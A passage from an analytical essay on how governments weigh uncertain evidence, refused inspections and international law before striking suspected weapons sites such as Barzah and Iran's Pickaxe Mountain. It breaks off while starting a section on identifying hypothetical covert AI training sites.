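Inspectors had already visited the Barzah research centre in Damascus when the United States, Britain and France destroyed it on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Douma. The three governments fired 105 missiles at three sites, 76 of them at Barzah, which the Pentagon described as a centre for developing, producing and testing chemical and biological weapons.

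The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspected Barzah twice in 2017. In March 2018, a few weeks before the strike, it reported that samples from the second visit showed no *scheduled chemicals*, the ones listed for control in the treaty banning chemical weapons. Its inspectors also saw no activity that broke the treaty.

Reporters walked through the ruins the day after the strike without protective clothing, and a staff member told them the centre had worked on medicines and antivenoms. The lack of poisonous fumes is good evidence against a large store of nerve agent, but weak evidence against research, which needs only small amounts.

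OPCW inspectors returned later in 2018, and one of their samples from Barzah did contain a scheduled chemical. It belonged to the same group as EMPTA, the compound in the al-Shifa soil. That group includes nerve-agent ingredients and their breakdown products, as well as some substances with civilian uses. The Assad government never explained the finding to the inspectors' satisfaction. The chemical may have been there in 2017, in a room or a drain that nobody sampled, or somebody may have brought it in afterwards.

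When three governments bombed Barzah, no one had proved that it was a weapons plant, but the inspectors had not ruled that out either. The 2017 inspections could have missed several kinds of weapons work. Syria knew that inspectors would come about twice a year and could have cleaned up beforehand. Much weapons design is done on computers and leaves no chemical trace. Chlorine, which the OPCW later concluded had been used at Douma, is not a scheduled chemical because industry uses so much of it. By April 2018, five months had also passed since the last visit.

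A second clean inspection, like a second soil test, adds little if it would go wrong for the same reason as the first. Suppose analysts start out 60 per cent sure that a laboratory does weapons work, and that an inspection would miss such work half the time. Two clean visits lower the probability to 27 per cent if their errors are independent, but only to 43 per cent if the owners hide the work the same way each time.

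### What a refusal proves

An innocent state may refuse to admit inspectors because inspections can harm its interests. Governments nevertheless often treat a refusal as an admission of guilt. This would be sensible if inspections had no drawbacks, since every innocent state would then admit inspectors to avoid being bombed.

A state may have other secrets at a suspected weapons site. An underground site might hold missiles or a command post, and a state at risk of attack would not want foreigners to measure its tunnels.

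A suspected state may want its enemies to think it is armed. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator that he had worried about Iran discovering how weak Iraq was. Convincing the Americans that he had no banned weapons would have meant convincing the Iranians too.

A government may also refuse inspectors because it thinks they are spies. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American intelligence had secretly used the UN inspectors' equipment in Iraq to listen to the Iraqi military. Governments that deny inspectors access have been able to cite this case ever since. North Korea's demand for $300 million suggests a simpler motive, which is to get money from those who badly want access.

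A refusal to admit inspectors is stronger evidence of guilt when fewer innocent states would refuse in the same circumstances. Suppose the initial probability of guilt is 40 per cent and nine in ten guilty states would refuse. If only three in ten innocent states would refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of guilt to 67 per cent. If eight in ten innocent states would refuse, perhaps because they face a threat of bombing, the ratio is about 1.1 and the probability rises only to 43 per cent.

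A state's refusal to allow inspections is very weak evidence against it if the accusing government has offered no concessions. The accusing government can accept inspectors from neutral countries, let the owners cover equipment unrelated to the suspicion, and promise not to attack the site while inspections continue. Each concession removes a reason an innocent state might have for refusing, so a state that still refuses looks more suspicious.

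### How better spying changes both sides

When inspectors cannot get in, a government may wait for better intelligence. *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) analyses this situation as a game in which one state may build a bomb and its enemy must use imperfect intelligence to decide whether to attack. If the builder knows roughly how good that intelligence is, an improvement affects the builder's choices as well as its enemy's.

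A much smaller game with invented payoffs shows how this works. A bomb is worth 10 units to the rival and costs 2 to build. A strike destroys any bomb and harms the rival by 10 units, whether or not the rival was building one. The government's action threshold is 17 per cent, as in the original example of a perfectly effective strike.

As in the simplified version of Debs and Monteiro's model, the only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable. If spies raise an alarm at 80 per cent of real sites and 20 per cent of harmless ones, the rival builds just often enough that an alarm is right 17 per cent of the time:

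P(build) / P(not build) = (0.17 / 0.83) × (0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 0.05

The government, for its part, bombs after just enough alarms (57 per cent of them) that the rival gains nothing on average by building. The same reasoning gives the other rows here:

| Quality of spying | Rival builds | Government strikes | Strikes that hit harmless sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 17% | 80% | 83% |
| Alarm at 80% of real and 20% of harmless sites | 5% | 13% | 83% |
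| Alarm at 80% of real and 5% of harmless sites | 1.3% | 3% | 83% |

Better spying makes bombs and strikes much rarer, but the strikes that remain are no more likely to hit real weapons sites. The rival responds by building less often, which lowers the share of alarms that are real by exactly as much as the drop in false alarms raises it. A government that judged its spies by how often its strikes hit real sites would see no improvement, although both sides were safer.

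This depends on the rival knowing about the improvement. If the government secretly cuts its false alarm rate from 20 to 5 per cent, the rival still builds 5 per cent of the time, and 46 per cent of alarms are correct. A secret improvement therefore helps the government catch a rival that is building, but it can't deter the rival from starting. A government that mainly wants to prevent a bomb has some reason to let its rival know how well it can detect building.

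Real governments are rarely as calculating as those in the game, and a rival may misjudge how good the spying is. The game also leaves out inspection. If an innocent state could easily prove its innocence, it would do so after an alarm, and the government would have much less reason to bomb harmless sites.

### Pickaxe Mountain

All these difficulties arise together at a granite mountain about two kilometres south of Iran's enrichment complex at Natanz. Its Iranian name is Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, and foreign analysts call it Pickaxe Mountain. According to Iran International's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council for first time* (2026), Iran began tunnelling there in the autumn of 2020, after an explosion widely blamed on Israel wrecked a workshop for assembling centrifuges at Natanz. Iran said it would put the replacement underground. The Institute for Science and International Security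 thinks the site has room for an enrichment plant as well, and probably for shaping uranium metal into parts for a weapon.

The United States did not strike Pickaxe Mountain in June 2025 or in the campaign that began in February 2026, as Cook (2026) notes in *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat*. In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported an Israeli claim that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain's tunnels the previous autumn. The report cited Israeli and American officials, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). Neither Israel nor the United States has published evidence for the claim.

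The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, examined six years of satellite images of the site. Its study, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026), found more construction in 2026 than at any earlier time. Workers had raised and hardened the tunnel entrances, paved roads and removed excavated material. But the study could "neither refute nor substantiate" the Israeli claim, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran said to step up work at Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). Because CSIS saw continuous building work, no tightening of security inside the site and only construction vehicles, it inferred that the site could not yet enrich uranium, if that was its purpose.

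Iran could be storing centrifuges in a half-built hall, so the finding that the site is not ready is only weak evidence against the Israeli claim. The surge in construction does little to support the claim, because an American president keeps threatening to bomb the tunnels and Iran would be hardening the entrances whether the tunnels held centrifuges, an assembly workshop or nothing yet. Even proof that centrifuges were inside would not show what the site is for, because Iran said in 2020 that it would assemble centrifuges there.

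Signs at a neighbouring site are just as ambiguous. Iran has altered the entrances to an older tunnel complex there, dating from 2007, to make access harder. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* suggests this may be meant to defend against attack or to hinder inspectors.

The IAEA has never been inside Pickaxe Mountain. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in September that the agency had seen signs of movement from above but had no concrete information about what was going on (Berman, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief says construction observed at Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain*). The agency also cannot test the Israeli claim by counting the centrifuges elsewhere. It does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because Iran has kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021 (IAEA, 2026, *Implementation of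 the NPT Safeguards Agreement*).

### Iran's reasons for keeping inspectors out

Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from ABNA24, an Iranian outlet that strongly supports the government, also argues that the United States can see the inspectors' information and might use it to choose targets.

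That fear is self-serving but reasonable. Iran International notes that air strikes hit the ventilation shafts of two other Iranian tunnel sites after published plans had shown them. An Iranian officer would not want anyone to draw a similar plan of Pickaxe Mountain.

Iran also bars inspectors from far more than this one mountain. Grossi said in November that they had been able to work only at the Bushehr power station, according to Perfil's *Rafael Grossi advirtió que el OIEA lleva más de un año*. Because Iran keeps inspectors out of nearly every site, including plants already in ruins, its refusal to let them into the mountain is weak evidence of what is there.

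The bombing cannot fully explain the lack of access, because inspectors did not get into the mountain between 2020 and the first strikes in June 2025 either. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places than ordinary safeguards do. Fear of sabotage may account for some of this, given what had happened at Natanz. But President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that satellite images could not settle what was in the mountain and called for the IAEA to verify it on the ground, and his government then did not arrange a visit, according to NDTV's *"Surge In Construction" Seen At Iran's Suspected Nuke Site At Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). The refusal is some evidence that Iran is hiding nuclear work, but much weaker evidence than it would be from a country at peace.

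### Threats that do not depend on evidence

President Trump has repeatedly threatened Iran's Pickaxe Mountain while giving different accounts of the activity there. On 13 July he said the United States saw no activity at the site, and in the same interview promised to "take out" the site. In September he reported "a little activity" and warned Iran "not to get cute". In early November, Cook reports, he said that attacking it would be no "big deal" and could be over in an hour. On 26 November he said he "would absolutely hit" the mountain if strikes resumed, but added, "we haven't seen any real activity there" (Rai (2026), in *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*).

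If the president means what he says, he would bomb the site in any new campaign whether or not there was anything in it, so an inspection would have no value to him. It would have little value to Iran either, since a clean report would not protect the mountain and might show American planners where to aim. The threats may be intended to deter Iran from putting anything in the tunnels, but that works only if Iran expects the United States to spare the mountain as long as it stays empty.

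The result is deadlock. In September the European Union said in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning at short notice. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that in November Grossi proposed gradual steps towards their return, and Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring under public threats of attack.

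No strike on the mountain or inspection of it had been reported by 4 December 2026. The United States was relying on a naval blockade, which Trump called sufficient, though he also told an interviewer that renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government (CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*).

The United States could offer Iran a narrower bargain modelled on Kumchang-ri. It would promise not to attack Pickaxe Mountain as long as inspectors could visit regularly, and leave the dispute about the rest of Iran's programme for later. Inspectors could quickly see whether the tunnels held rows of centrifuges or the pipework for them. They would still not know what had happened to the 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium if it was somewhere else. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran has declared at Isfahan.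 And Iran may not trust a promise from the United States, which bombed it in 2026 two days after a round of talks.

### When waiting makes a site too hard to destroy

Some people argue for striking soon because the owners of a suspected site will use any delay to bury and harden it. In the factory example, a strike today would remove 80 per cent of the danger. If the owners fortified the site while inspectors negotiated, and a later strike would remove only 40 per cent, the expected harm would be 29 for inspecting first and 22 for striking at once. Inspecting first is better only if a later strike would remove at least about 61 per cent of the danger.

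The argument is sound, but it assumes that a strike would work well now. At Pickaxe Mountain, that may have stopped being true years ago. Iran International puts the facility at least 100 metres under the mountain, though CSIS warns that satellite images cannot reliably establish its depth. The largest American conventional bomb, the GBU-57, reportedly penetrates about 18 metres of concrete or 61 metres of earth, and CSIS thinks it may be unable to destroy the complex. If bombing would remove only 30 per cent of the danger, there is little opportunity to lose by waiting. With the other figures unchanged, the expected harm is 42 from striking now, 40 from doing nothing and 32 from inspecting first.

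Bombers could still collapse the entrances and hit the power supply or ventilation. Iran is reinforcing the entrances, so such strikes may be getting less effective, which is probably the strongest argument for acting soon. But the Institute for Science and International Security expects hitting the entrances alone to keep Iran out only temporarily. Somebody would then have to watch the mountain for signs of digging, and perhaps bomb it again. The institute thinks the unfinished site is better suited to sabotage or a ground attack, which may well become impossible once Iran finishes building and tightens security.

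Waiting can also help the attacker. In 2012 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran's programme was entering a "zone of immunity" in which Israeli bombs could no longer stop it. He had Fordow in mind, which the United States bombed in 2025 with a weapon Israel did not have. JNS's *US evaluates advanced bunker-busting capabilities as secret Iranian nuclear fortress expands* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered a prototype of that weapon's successor in September 2025 and paid for urgent repairs to an underground test site in New Mexico shortly before the war in February. It is still unclear whether American bombs will improve faster than Iran can build deeper sites.

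A government that waits should decide in advance what would make it stop waiting. An enrichment plant needs electricity, cooling, ventilation and deliveries, and some of these would probably show up in satellite images before the plant was running. Smaller activities are much harder to spot. A few lorries could carry all of Iran's highly enriched uranium into the mountain, and a workshop for shaping uranium metal might look the same from outside as the building site already there.

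## What international law requires a state to prove

Suppose the American president decided to strike if an enrichment plant started up inside Pickaxe Mountain, and satellite images later showed this happening. He would have good evidence of a plant, but on the usual reading of international law he would also need evidence of an attack that Iran had begun or was about to begin.

Whether a state may use force against another at all is a separate legal question from whether its forces may hit a particular building. A state with the right to defend itself still breaks the law if it deliberately bombs a school, and hitting a real weapons factory does not make an unlawful war lawful.

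### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs", but must immediately report its actions to the Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the state using force bears the burden of justifying it.

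Lawyers disagree about when the right of self-defence begins. O'Connell (2002), in *The Myth of Preemptive Self-Defense*, takes the strict view that a state may act only once an attack is under way or has already happened, and needs the Security Council's approval to act earlier. The United States and some other governments would also allow a state to act against an imminent attack. The classic test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces crossed the border and burned it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told Britain to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

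Few strikes on weapons sites could pass Webster's test. A government that has watched a building for months has had plenty of time to deliberate, and it can usually try inspections or talks first. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of military law, proposes asking instead whether the defender is about to lose its last chance to prevent an attack. This looser test would help a government facing a reactor about to start up, but the government would still need good evidence that the reactor's owner intended to attack.

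Preventive strikes have much less support. The law professor Anthony D'Amato argued that Article 2(4) did not forbid Israel's raid on Osirak because the raid took none of Iraq's territory and left its government in place. The Security Council rejected that view when it unanimously condemned the raid. The United States said in 1981 that a state's military capacity to injure another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, quotes this in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) and adds that even in 2003 the United States did not claim a right of preventive self-defence against Iraq, but relied on Iraq's breach of a ceasefire resolution. The law may be changing. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, an Oxford handbook chapter, finds that practice and scholarship on the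 timing of self-defence are still developing, especially where terrorists or weapons of mass destruction are involved.

Under either the strict rule or the *Caroline* test, a state can prove everything about a site and still have no right to bomb it. Hayden had no real doubt that al-Kibar was for weapons, but nobody claimed that Syria was about to attack anyone.

### What the International Court of Justice has accepted

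The UN Charter sets no standard of proof. The best guide is the rulings of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states that have accepted its authority.

The International Court of Justice's first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), arose after two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, killing more than forty sailors. Britain could not show who had laid the mines, but the Court held Albania responsible because its coastal lookouts must have noticed the minelaying. The judges reasoned that a state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the state it accuses controls the territory, as long as the inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt". Britain also alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines, and offered testimony from a former Yugoslav naval officer who repeated what others had told him. The Court found this insufficient because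 such a grave charge required a higher degree of certainty.

Without Albania's permission, Britain had returned to sweep the channel and collect mines as evidence. The Court ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty. A government that seized proof from a suspected weapons site without the host state's consent would face the same objection.

In *Nicaragua* (1986), the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador against Nicaragua, which had allegedly armed Salvadoran rebels. The Court found insufficient evidence that Nicaragua was responsible, and held that supplying weapons would not be an armed attack even if proven. It said that it needed "convincing evidence" but did not explain how convincing that evidence had to be.

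*Oil Platforms* (2003) arose from American attacks on Iranian oil installations in the Persian Gulf in October 1987 and April 1988 (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018, *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*). The first attack followed a missile strike on a tanker flying the American flag, and the second followed a mine explosion that damaged an American warship, the USS Samuel B. Roberts. Navy divers found other mines nearby, with serial numbers that pointed to Iran. The International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because Iraq was laying mines in the Gulf too. It held that the United States had not proved its claim of self-defence.

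Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, infers from *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* that the Court applied a "clear and convincing" standard, which lies between a balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the Court demanded convincing evidence of some alleged attacks but, on Green's reading, accepted a balance of probabilities for another. His inference is plausible but rests on scattered adjectives. In her *Separate Opinion* in *Oil Platforms*, Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised her colleagues for not identifying the standard, and Judge Thomas Buergenthal asked what "insufficient" evidence meant.

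These cases are of limited help because they all concerned past events. The Court has never ruled on how probable a future attack must be.

Higgins also wrote that the graver the charge, the more confidence the Court must have in the evidence. An action threshold, by contrast, usually falls as the possible harm grows. A court can ask for more proof because it is assigning blame for something that has already happened, while a leader is trying to prevent harm. The main proposals for a legal standard differ largely over which of these concerns should take priority.

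### A fixed standard

O'Connell has long argued that a state should need clear and convincing evidence before it uses force in self-defence. She bases this partly on American practice. As Green reports, she found that the United States claimed "compelling" or "convincing" evidence when it struck Libya in 1986, Iraq in 1993, and Sudan and Afghanistan in 1998. Her list includes the strike on al-Shifa in Sudan, so it shows more about what governments feel obliged to claim than about what they can prove.

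A fixed standard of proof is the same whatever the stakes. If "clear and convincing" means about 75 per cent certainty, a government may act when it is 80 per cent sure of a minor raid but not when it is 70 per cent sure of an imminent nuclear attack.

O'Connell's defenders can reply that the standard applies only to a state acting on its own authority, and that a government with weaker evidence can ask the Security Council for permission. Defenders can also point out that governments overrate their own evidence. If officials who are 90 per cent sure can be right less than six times in ten, a 75 per cent standard is less strict than it looks.

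Cheng and Valaitis, in *Shaping an Obama Doctrine of Preemptive Force*, give another reason for a high standard of proof. They analysed sixty years of attacks by and on the United States and detected no overall fall in attacks on the country as a result of its military action. Their interviews in Pakistan and Iran suggested that such action increases hostility. These findings are useful evidence against routinely striking first, but they can't show what would have followed from any one strike on a weapons site. The appeal to the Security Council is also less reassuring when a permanent member can veto the request.

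### A standard that varies with the danger

Waxman (2009), in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons*, would judge a strike by *objective reasonableness*. He assumes that in the hardest cases the intelligence will be open to reasonable debate and impossible to resolve with high certainty. He therefore asks whether a reasonable government with the same information would have thought force necessary. Such a government would weigh the probability that the weapons exist against the damage they could do. It would also consider the suspect state's behaviour, such as whether it had used such weapons before or obstructed inspectors. Waxman presents this as a narrow exception to the rule that the Security Council must authorise force.

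This is close to an action threshold, and a government that wants a war can abuse it in the same way, by exaggerating the harm. Michael Reisman, whose work Cheng and Valaitis discuss, found another danger, which is that other states began to claim the right to judge threats for themselves when the Bush administration did. India and Pakistan could each decide that the other's arsenal made an early strike reasonable.

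Waxman answers that the test is objective. Other governments and later inquiries would decide what was reasonable, so an attacker could not simply cite its own fears. He also thinks the test can work alongside the UN Security Council. In November 2002, for instance, the Council ordered Iraq to give a full account of its weapons and admit inspectors, which placed part of the burden of proof on Iraq through an agreed procedure.

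Waxman's test is more sensible for a leader deciding whether to strike, but it is weaker as a rule for restraining leaders. His use of a state's conduct as evidence also needs care, because a state without banned weapons may still obstruct inspectors, as Saddam Hussein's Iraq did.

### Review before and after the strike

*The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) focuses on changing states' incentives rather than on probability. Before striking, a state would make a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree to let an impartial body examine the site afterwards. It would face penalties if its claims proved false or its force excessive. States that had opposed a justified strike could also be penalised. If the Council blocked the proposal, the state could take it to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

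The formula for the action threshold shows how this could work. A strike that would remove 30 per cent of a danger of 100, with a basic cost of 5, has a threshold of 19 per cent if the attacker counts only 1 unit of embarrassment for hitting a harmless site. A penalty worth 30 units for that mistake would raise the threshold to 59 per cent:

(5 + 31) / (30 + 31) = 0.59

Nobody would have to agree on a standard of proof, because the attacker would want better evidence for its own sake.

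But somebody has to impose the penalty. In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, Keohane himself names two conditions for accountability: those holding power to account must have information and be able to impose sanctions. Neither condition holds for a permanent member of the Security Council with secret intelligence. The philosopher Steven Lee also disputes the case for preventive force on moral grounds in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), and a later penalty does not help people killed by a mistaken strike.

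Penalties could include compensation that the attacker pays into a fund before the strike, so that collecting it would not depend on the attacker's later cooperation. In *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, Buchanan and Keohane also suggest starting informally. For drone strikes, they propose that states publish their decision procedures in advance and justify particular strikes afterwards, and that an independent ombudsperson investigate abuses. A powerful state could still ignore the ombudsperson, but it would have to do so publicly.

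The penalties would also need to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck. A government that is honestly 80 per cent sure a site makes weapons will still be wrong one time in five, while another may bomb a real weapons factory on a guess. An impartial body that examined only the ruins would punish the first government when it was wrong and praise the second, so it would also have to see the intelligence behind each strike.

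### The justifications for bombing Iran

The United States has sent the Council two letters about its strikes on Iran. On 27 June 2025, five days after it bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, it wrote that it had acted in the collective self-defence of Israel. Finucane objected that the letter identified no Iranian armed attack on Israel that could have justified this. Iran was firing missiles at Israel when the United States struck, but Israel had started the bombing nine days earlier. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Opinio Juris, 2026) explains, in discussing the later war, that a state has no right to defend itself against another state's lawful self-defence.

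The second letter, the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), is broader. The United States wrote that it was protecting its forces, its allies and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and again defending Israel. It listed Iranian misdeeds back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979, and accused Iran of building missiles to shield its "efforts to reconstitute its nuclear program". It also said it had exhausted peaceful measures. Finucane disputes this because, according to the Omani mediators, technical talks were due the following week.

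The letter contains little evidence about weapons, even though it was meant to justify a war. It names no nuclear site and gives no estimate of how soon Iran could have a bomb. Six days earlier, Trump had told congressional leaders that Iran would have had one within two weeks, but his diplomats did not repeat this to the Council. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had offered a different argument, about pre-emption, reportedly first in a secret briefing to congressional leaders. Just Security recounts that Trump contradicted this argument within hours of Rubio making it in public.

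In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a fuller defence. He argued that the attack was part of an armed conflict that had been going on "for years and, at the very least, since June 2025" (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). Lewis and Zengerle report that he therefore saw no need to assess whether an Iranian attack was imminent. He dated Israel's conflict with Iran at least to Iran's missile attacks of 2024, in the same statement, which appears in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*.

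If Rubinstein is right, the United States had nothing further to prove about Iran's plans, because a state already at war does not have to justify each battle as a new act of self-defence. Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) supports this argument with a statement by Brian Egan, a legal adviser in the Obama administration. However, Egan was describing conflicts with armed groups, which rarely sign ceasefires, whereas the American defence secretary had said that the June 2025 strikes on Iran led to a ceasefire agreement.

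Finucane's main objection is that the existence of a war does not show that anyone had the right to start or resume it. He points out that Russia has been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, yet its 2022 invasion was still illegal. This seems right, because on Rubinstein's theory, two enemies that had once exchanged fire could bomb each other's suspected weapons sites for years without showing that the sites were dangerous.

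Iran also invokes Article 51. In a June 2026 letter, reproduced in Mehr News' *Iran taken lawful steps in self-defense against aggression* (2026), it defended its 7 June attack on Israel as a proportionate response to ceasefire violations. The Better World Campaign cites a Mexican count of at least 78 uses of the article since 2021. States evidently still think they should give a legal reason, but the practice is now so routine that a letter proves very little.

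### Whether this building may be hit

The second legal question, whether a particular target is lawful, applies however the fighting began. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 52, an attacker may hit an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt about an object normally devoted to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. Article 57 also requires the attacker to "do everything feasible" to verify the target, and to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

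The presumption of civilian use would protect a medicine factory like al-Shifa better than a tunnel under a mountain, because only the factory is a normally civilian type of object. Even for the factory, the treaty does not specify how much doubt rules out an attack. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave one answer in the 2003 *Galić* case by asking whether someone in the attacker's position, with the information available, could reasonably believe that the object was being used for military action. Under this test, an attacker needs more than a guess but does not have to rule out every possibility of error.

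How much a state can feasibly verify depends heavily on time. A pilot under fire may have only seconds to look at a building, whereas a government that has watched a factory for months can take another sample or consult a second laboratory. The duty to verify is therefore strictest for a planned strike on a fixed site. The United Nations mission that examined the Minab school strike applied this duty when it found that the United States had not done everything feasible.

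More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Customary law, the general practices that states accept as legally binding, also requires feasible precautions, and the United States agrees in principle. But it long disagreed about how to treat people and objects whose status was in doubt. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual, reversing this position and instructing commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

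The revision bars a commander with no information from attacking, but it does not settle how strongly the information must point to a military use before an attack. A positive soil test that leaves a 46 per cent chance of a weapons plant does, in a loose sense, "indicate" one. A commander who took the presumption seriously would want at least a probability well above half. The manual is also guidance to American forces, and the owner of a bombed factory cannot sue over a breach of it.

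### Who can enforce the rules

A state that claims self-defence is the first to judge whether its claim is justified. No one else checks its evidence before the strike, and hardly anyone can afterwards. The Security Council can disagree, but its permanent members, including the United States, can veto any resolution against themselves. On 12 March 2026 the Council condemned Iran's retaliation against the Gulf states and Jordan without mentioning the American and Israeli bombing, an omission that Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) criticises.

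The ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent after Nicaragua sued it. Iran could bring *Oil Platforms* only because a 1955 friendship treaty, which the United States has since ended, gave the Court authority over disputes between the two countries. The judgment came fifteen years after the last attack.

Prosecutors face a different obstacle when many people share a mistake. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav tribunal recommended no investigation into the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because the aircrew had received the wrong target and senior commanders had received wrong information from another agency. This was fair to each of them, but it meant that nobody answered for the error in court.

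Salah Idris, the owner of al-Shifa, and his company first sued in American courts for $50 million in compensation for the factory and lost in 2004. In a second case, *El-Shifa v. United States*, they argued that the failure to compensate them violated international law and that officials had defamed Idris by linking him to bin Laden. In June 2010 the full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dismissed the claims because they raised a *political question*, one that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. To decide whether the strike was a mistake, the judges would have had to say how good intelligence must be before a president acts on it, and they held that courts have no standards for doing so.

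Four of the nine judges agreed only with the result. One of them, Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, thought the claims should be dismissed simply because they had no legal basis. He warned that the majority's approach would systematically favour presidents over Congress, since courts might refuse to enforce laws that Congress had passed to limit presidents. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. No court ever examined the soil sample, so the government's victory does not show whether it contained EMPTA.

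### Secret evidence and partial disclosure

A review is of little use if the attacker can withhold its evidence, but governments have real reasons for secrecy. Releasing a photograph taken inside a reactor can expose the person who took it, and releasing an intercepted message shows an enemy which of its codes are broken. After President Ronald Reagan described intercepted Libyan messages to justify the 1986 bombing, Libya reportedly changed its codes.

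International courts have been lenient toward states that withhold evidence on grounds of secrecy. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to hand over naval orders because they were secret, and the judges did not hold the refusal against it. In 1985 the United States withdrew from the *Nicaragua* case, saying among other things that it would not show sensitive intelligence to a court with judges from the Soviet bloc. The judges decided the case without US participation and found the US evidence insufficient. A state that keeps its best evidence secret may therefore lose a case it could have won, although this matters little to a state that intends to ignore the judgment.

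Partial disclosure can protect a source while letting others test some of the claim. O'Connell praises the United States for waiting to use force until it had established who was responsible for the September 2001 attacks. On 4 October, three days before the bombing of Afghanistan began, Britain published a summary of the evidence against al-Qaeda, warning that it was not a case fit for a court. American officials also briefed NATO allies in secret. The case against al-Qaeda proved correct, and bin Laden later claimed responsibility. Powell's presentation on Iraq sixteen months later was more detailed but much less accurate.

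How much a disclosure proves depends on who chooses the material. Suppose outsiders give a government's case a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If governments publish an impressive summary for 95 per cent of sound cases and 80 per cent of unsound ones, the summary raises that probability to only 54 per cent. Now suppose the government instead shows the public nothing but opens the full file to a panel of foreign experts who have promised secrecy. If such panels endorse 90 per cent of sound cases and 20 per cent of unsound ones, their endorsement raises the probability to 82 per cent.

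A panel of this kind would need members whom the accused state's allies also trust, and a government may fear that one of them will leak. The government could reduce that risk by hiding names and dates, or by giving the panel only material that can be checked independently, such as half of a soil sample. Some evidence becomes less sensitive once the site is gone, as the photographs of al-Kibar did. A government could promise before a strike to publish such material by a fixed date, so that it could not wait to see whether the ruins supported its case before deciding whether to publish.

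## How a covert AI training site would be identified

A *covert AI training site* is a concealed data centre where somebody trains advanced AI models in breach of an agreement or against another state's declared limits. Unlike some other suspected sites, it would leave no sample, such as soil, for a panel of foreign experts to test. No international agreement limits AI training yet, so the cases here are hypothetical. Researchers have proposed several such agreements because they fear that very capable models could cause a catastrophe, and any state that signed one would want to know whether the others were cheating.

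Training builds a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Running the finished model for its users, known as serving or *inference*, can use the same chips. An accusation of covert training therefore makes five claims:

- *A site exists.*
- *It holds many advanced chips.*
- *The chips are training a model*, not serving users.
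- *The training exceeds the limit.*
- *A particular government or company is responsible.*

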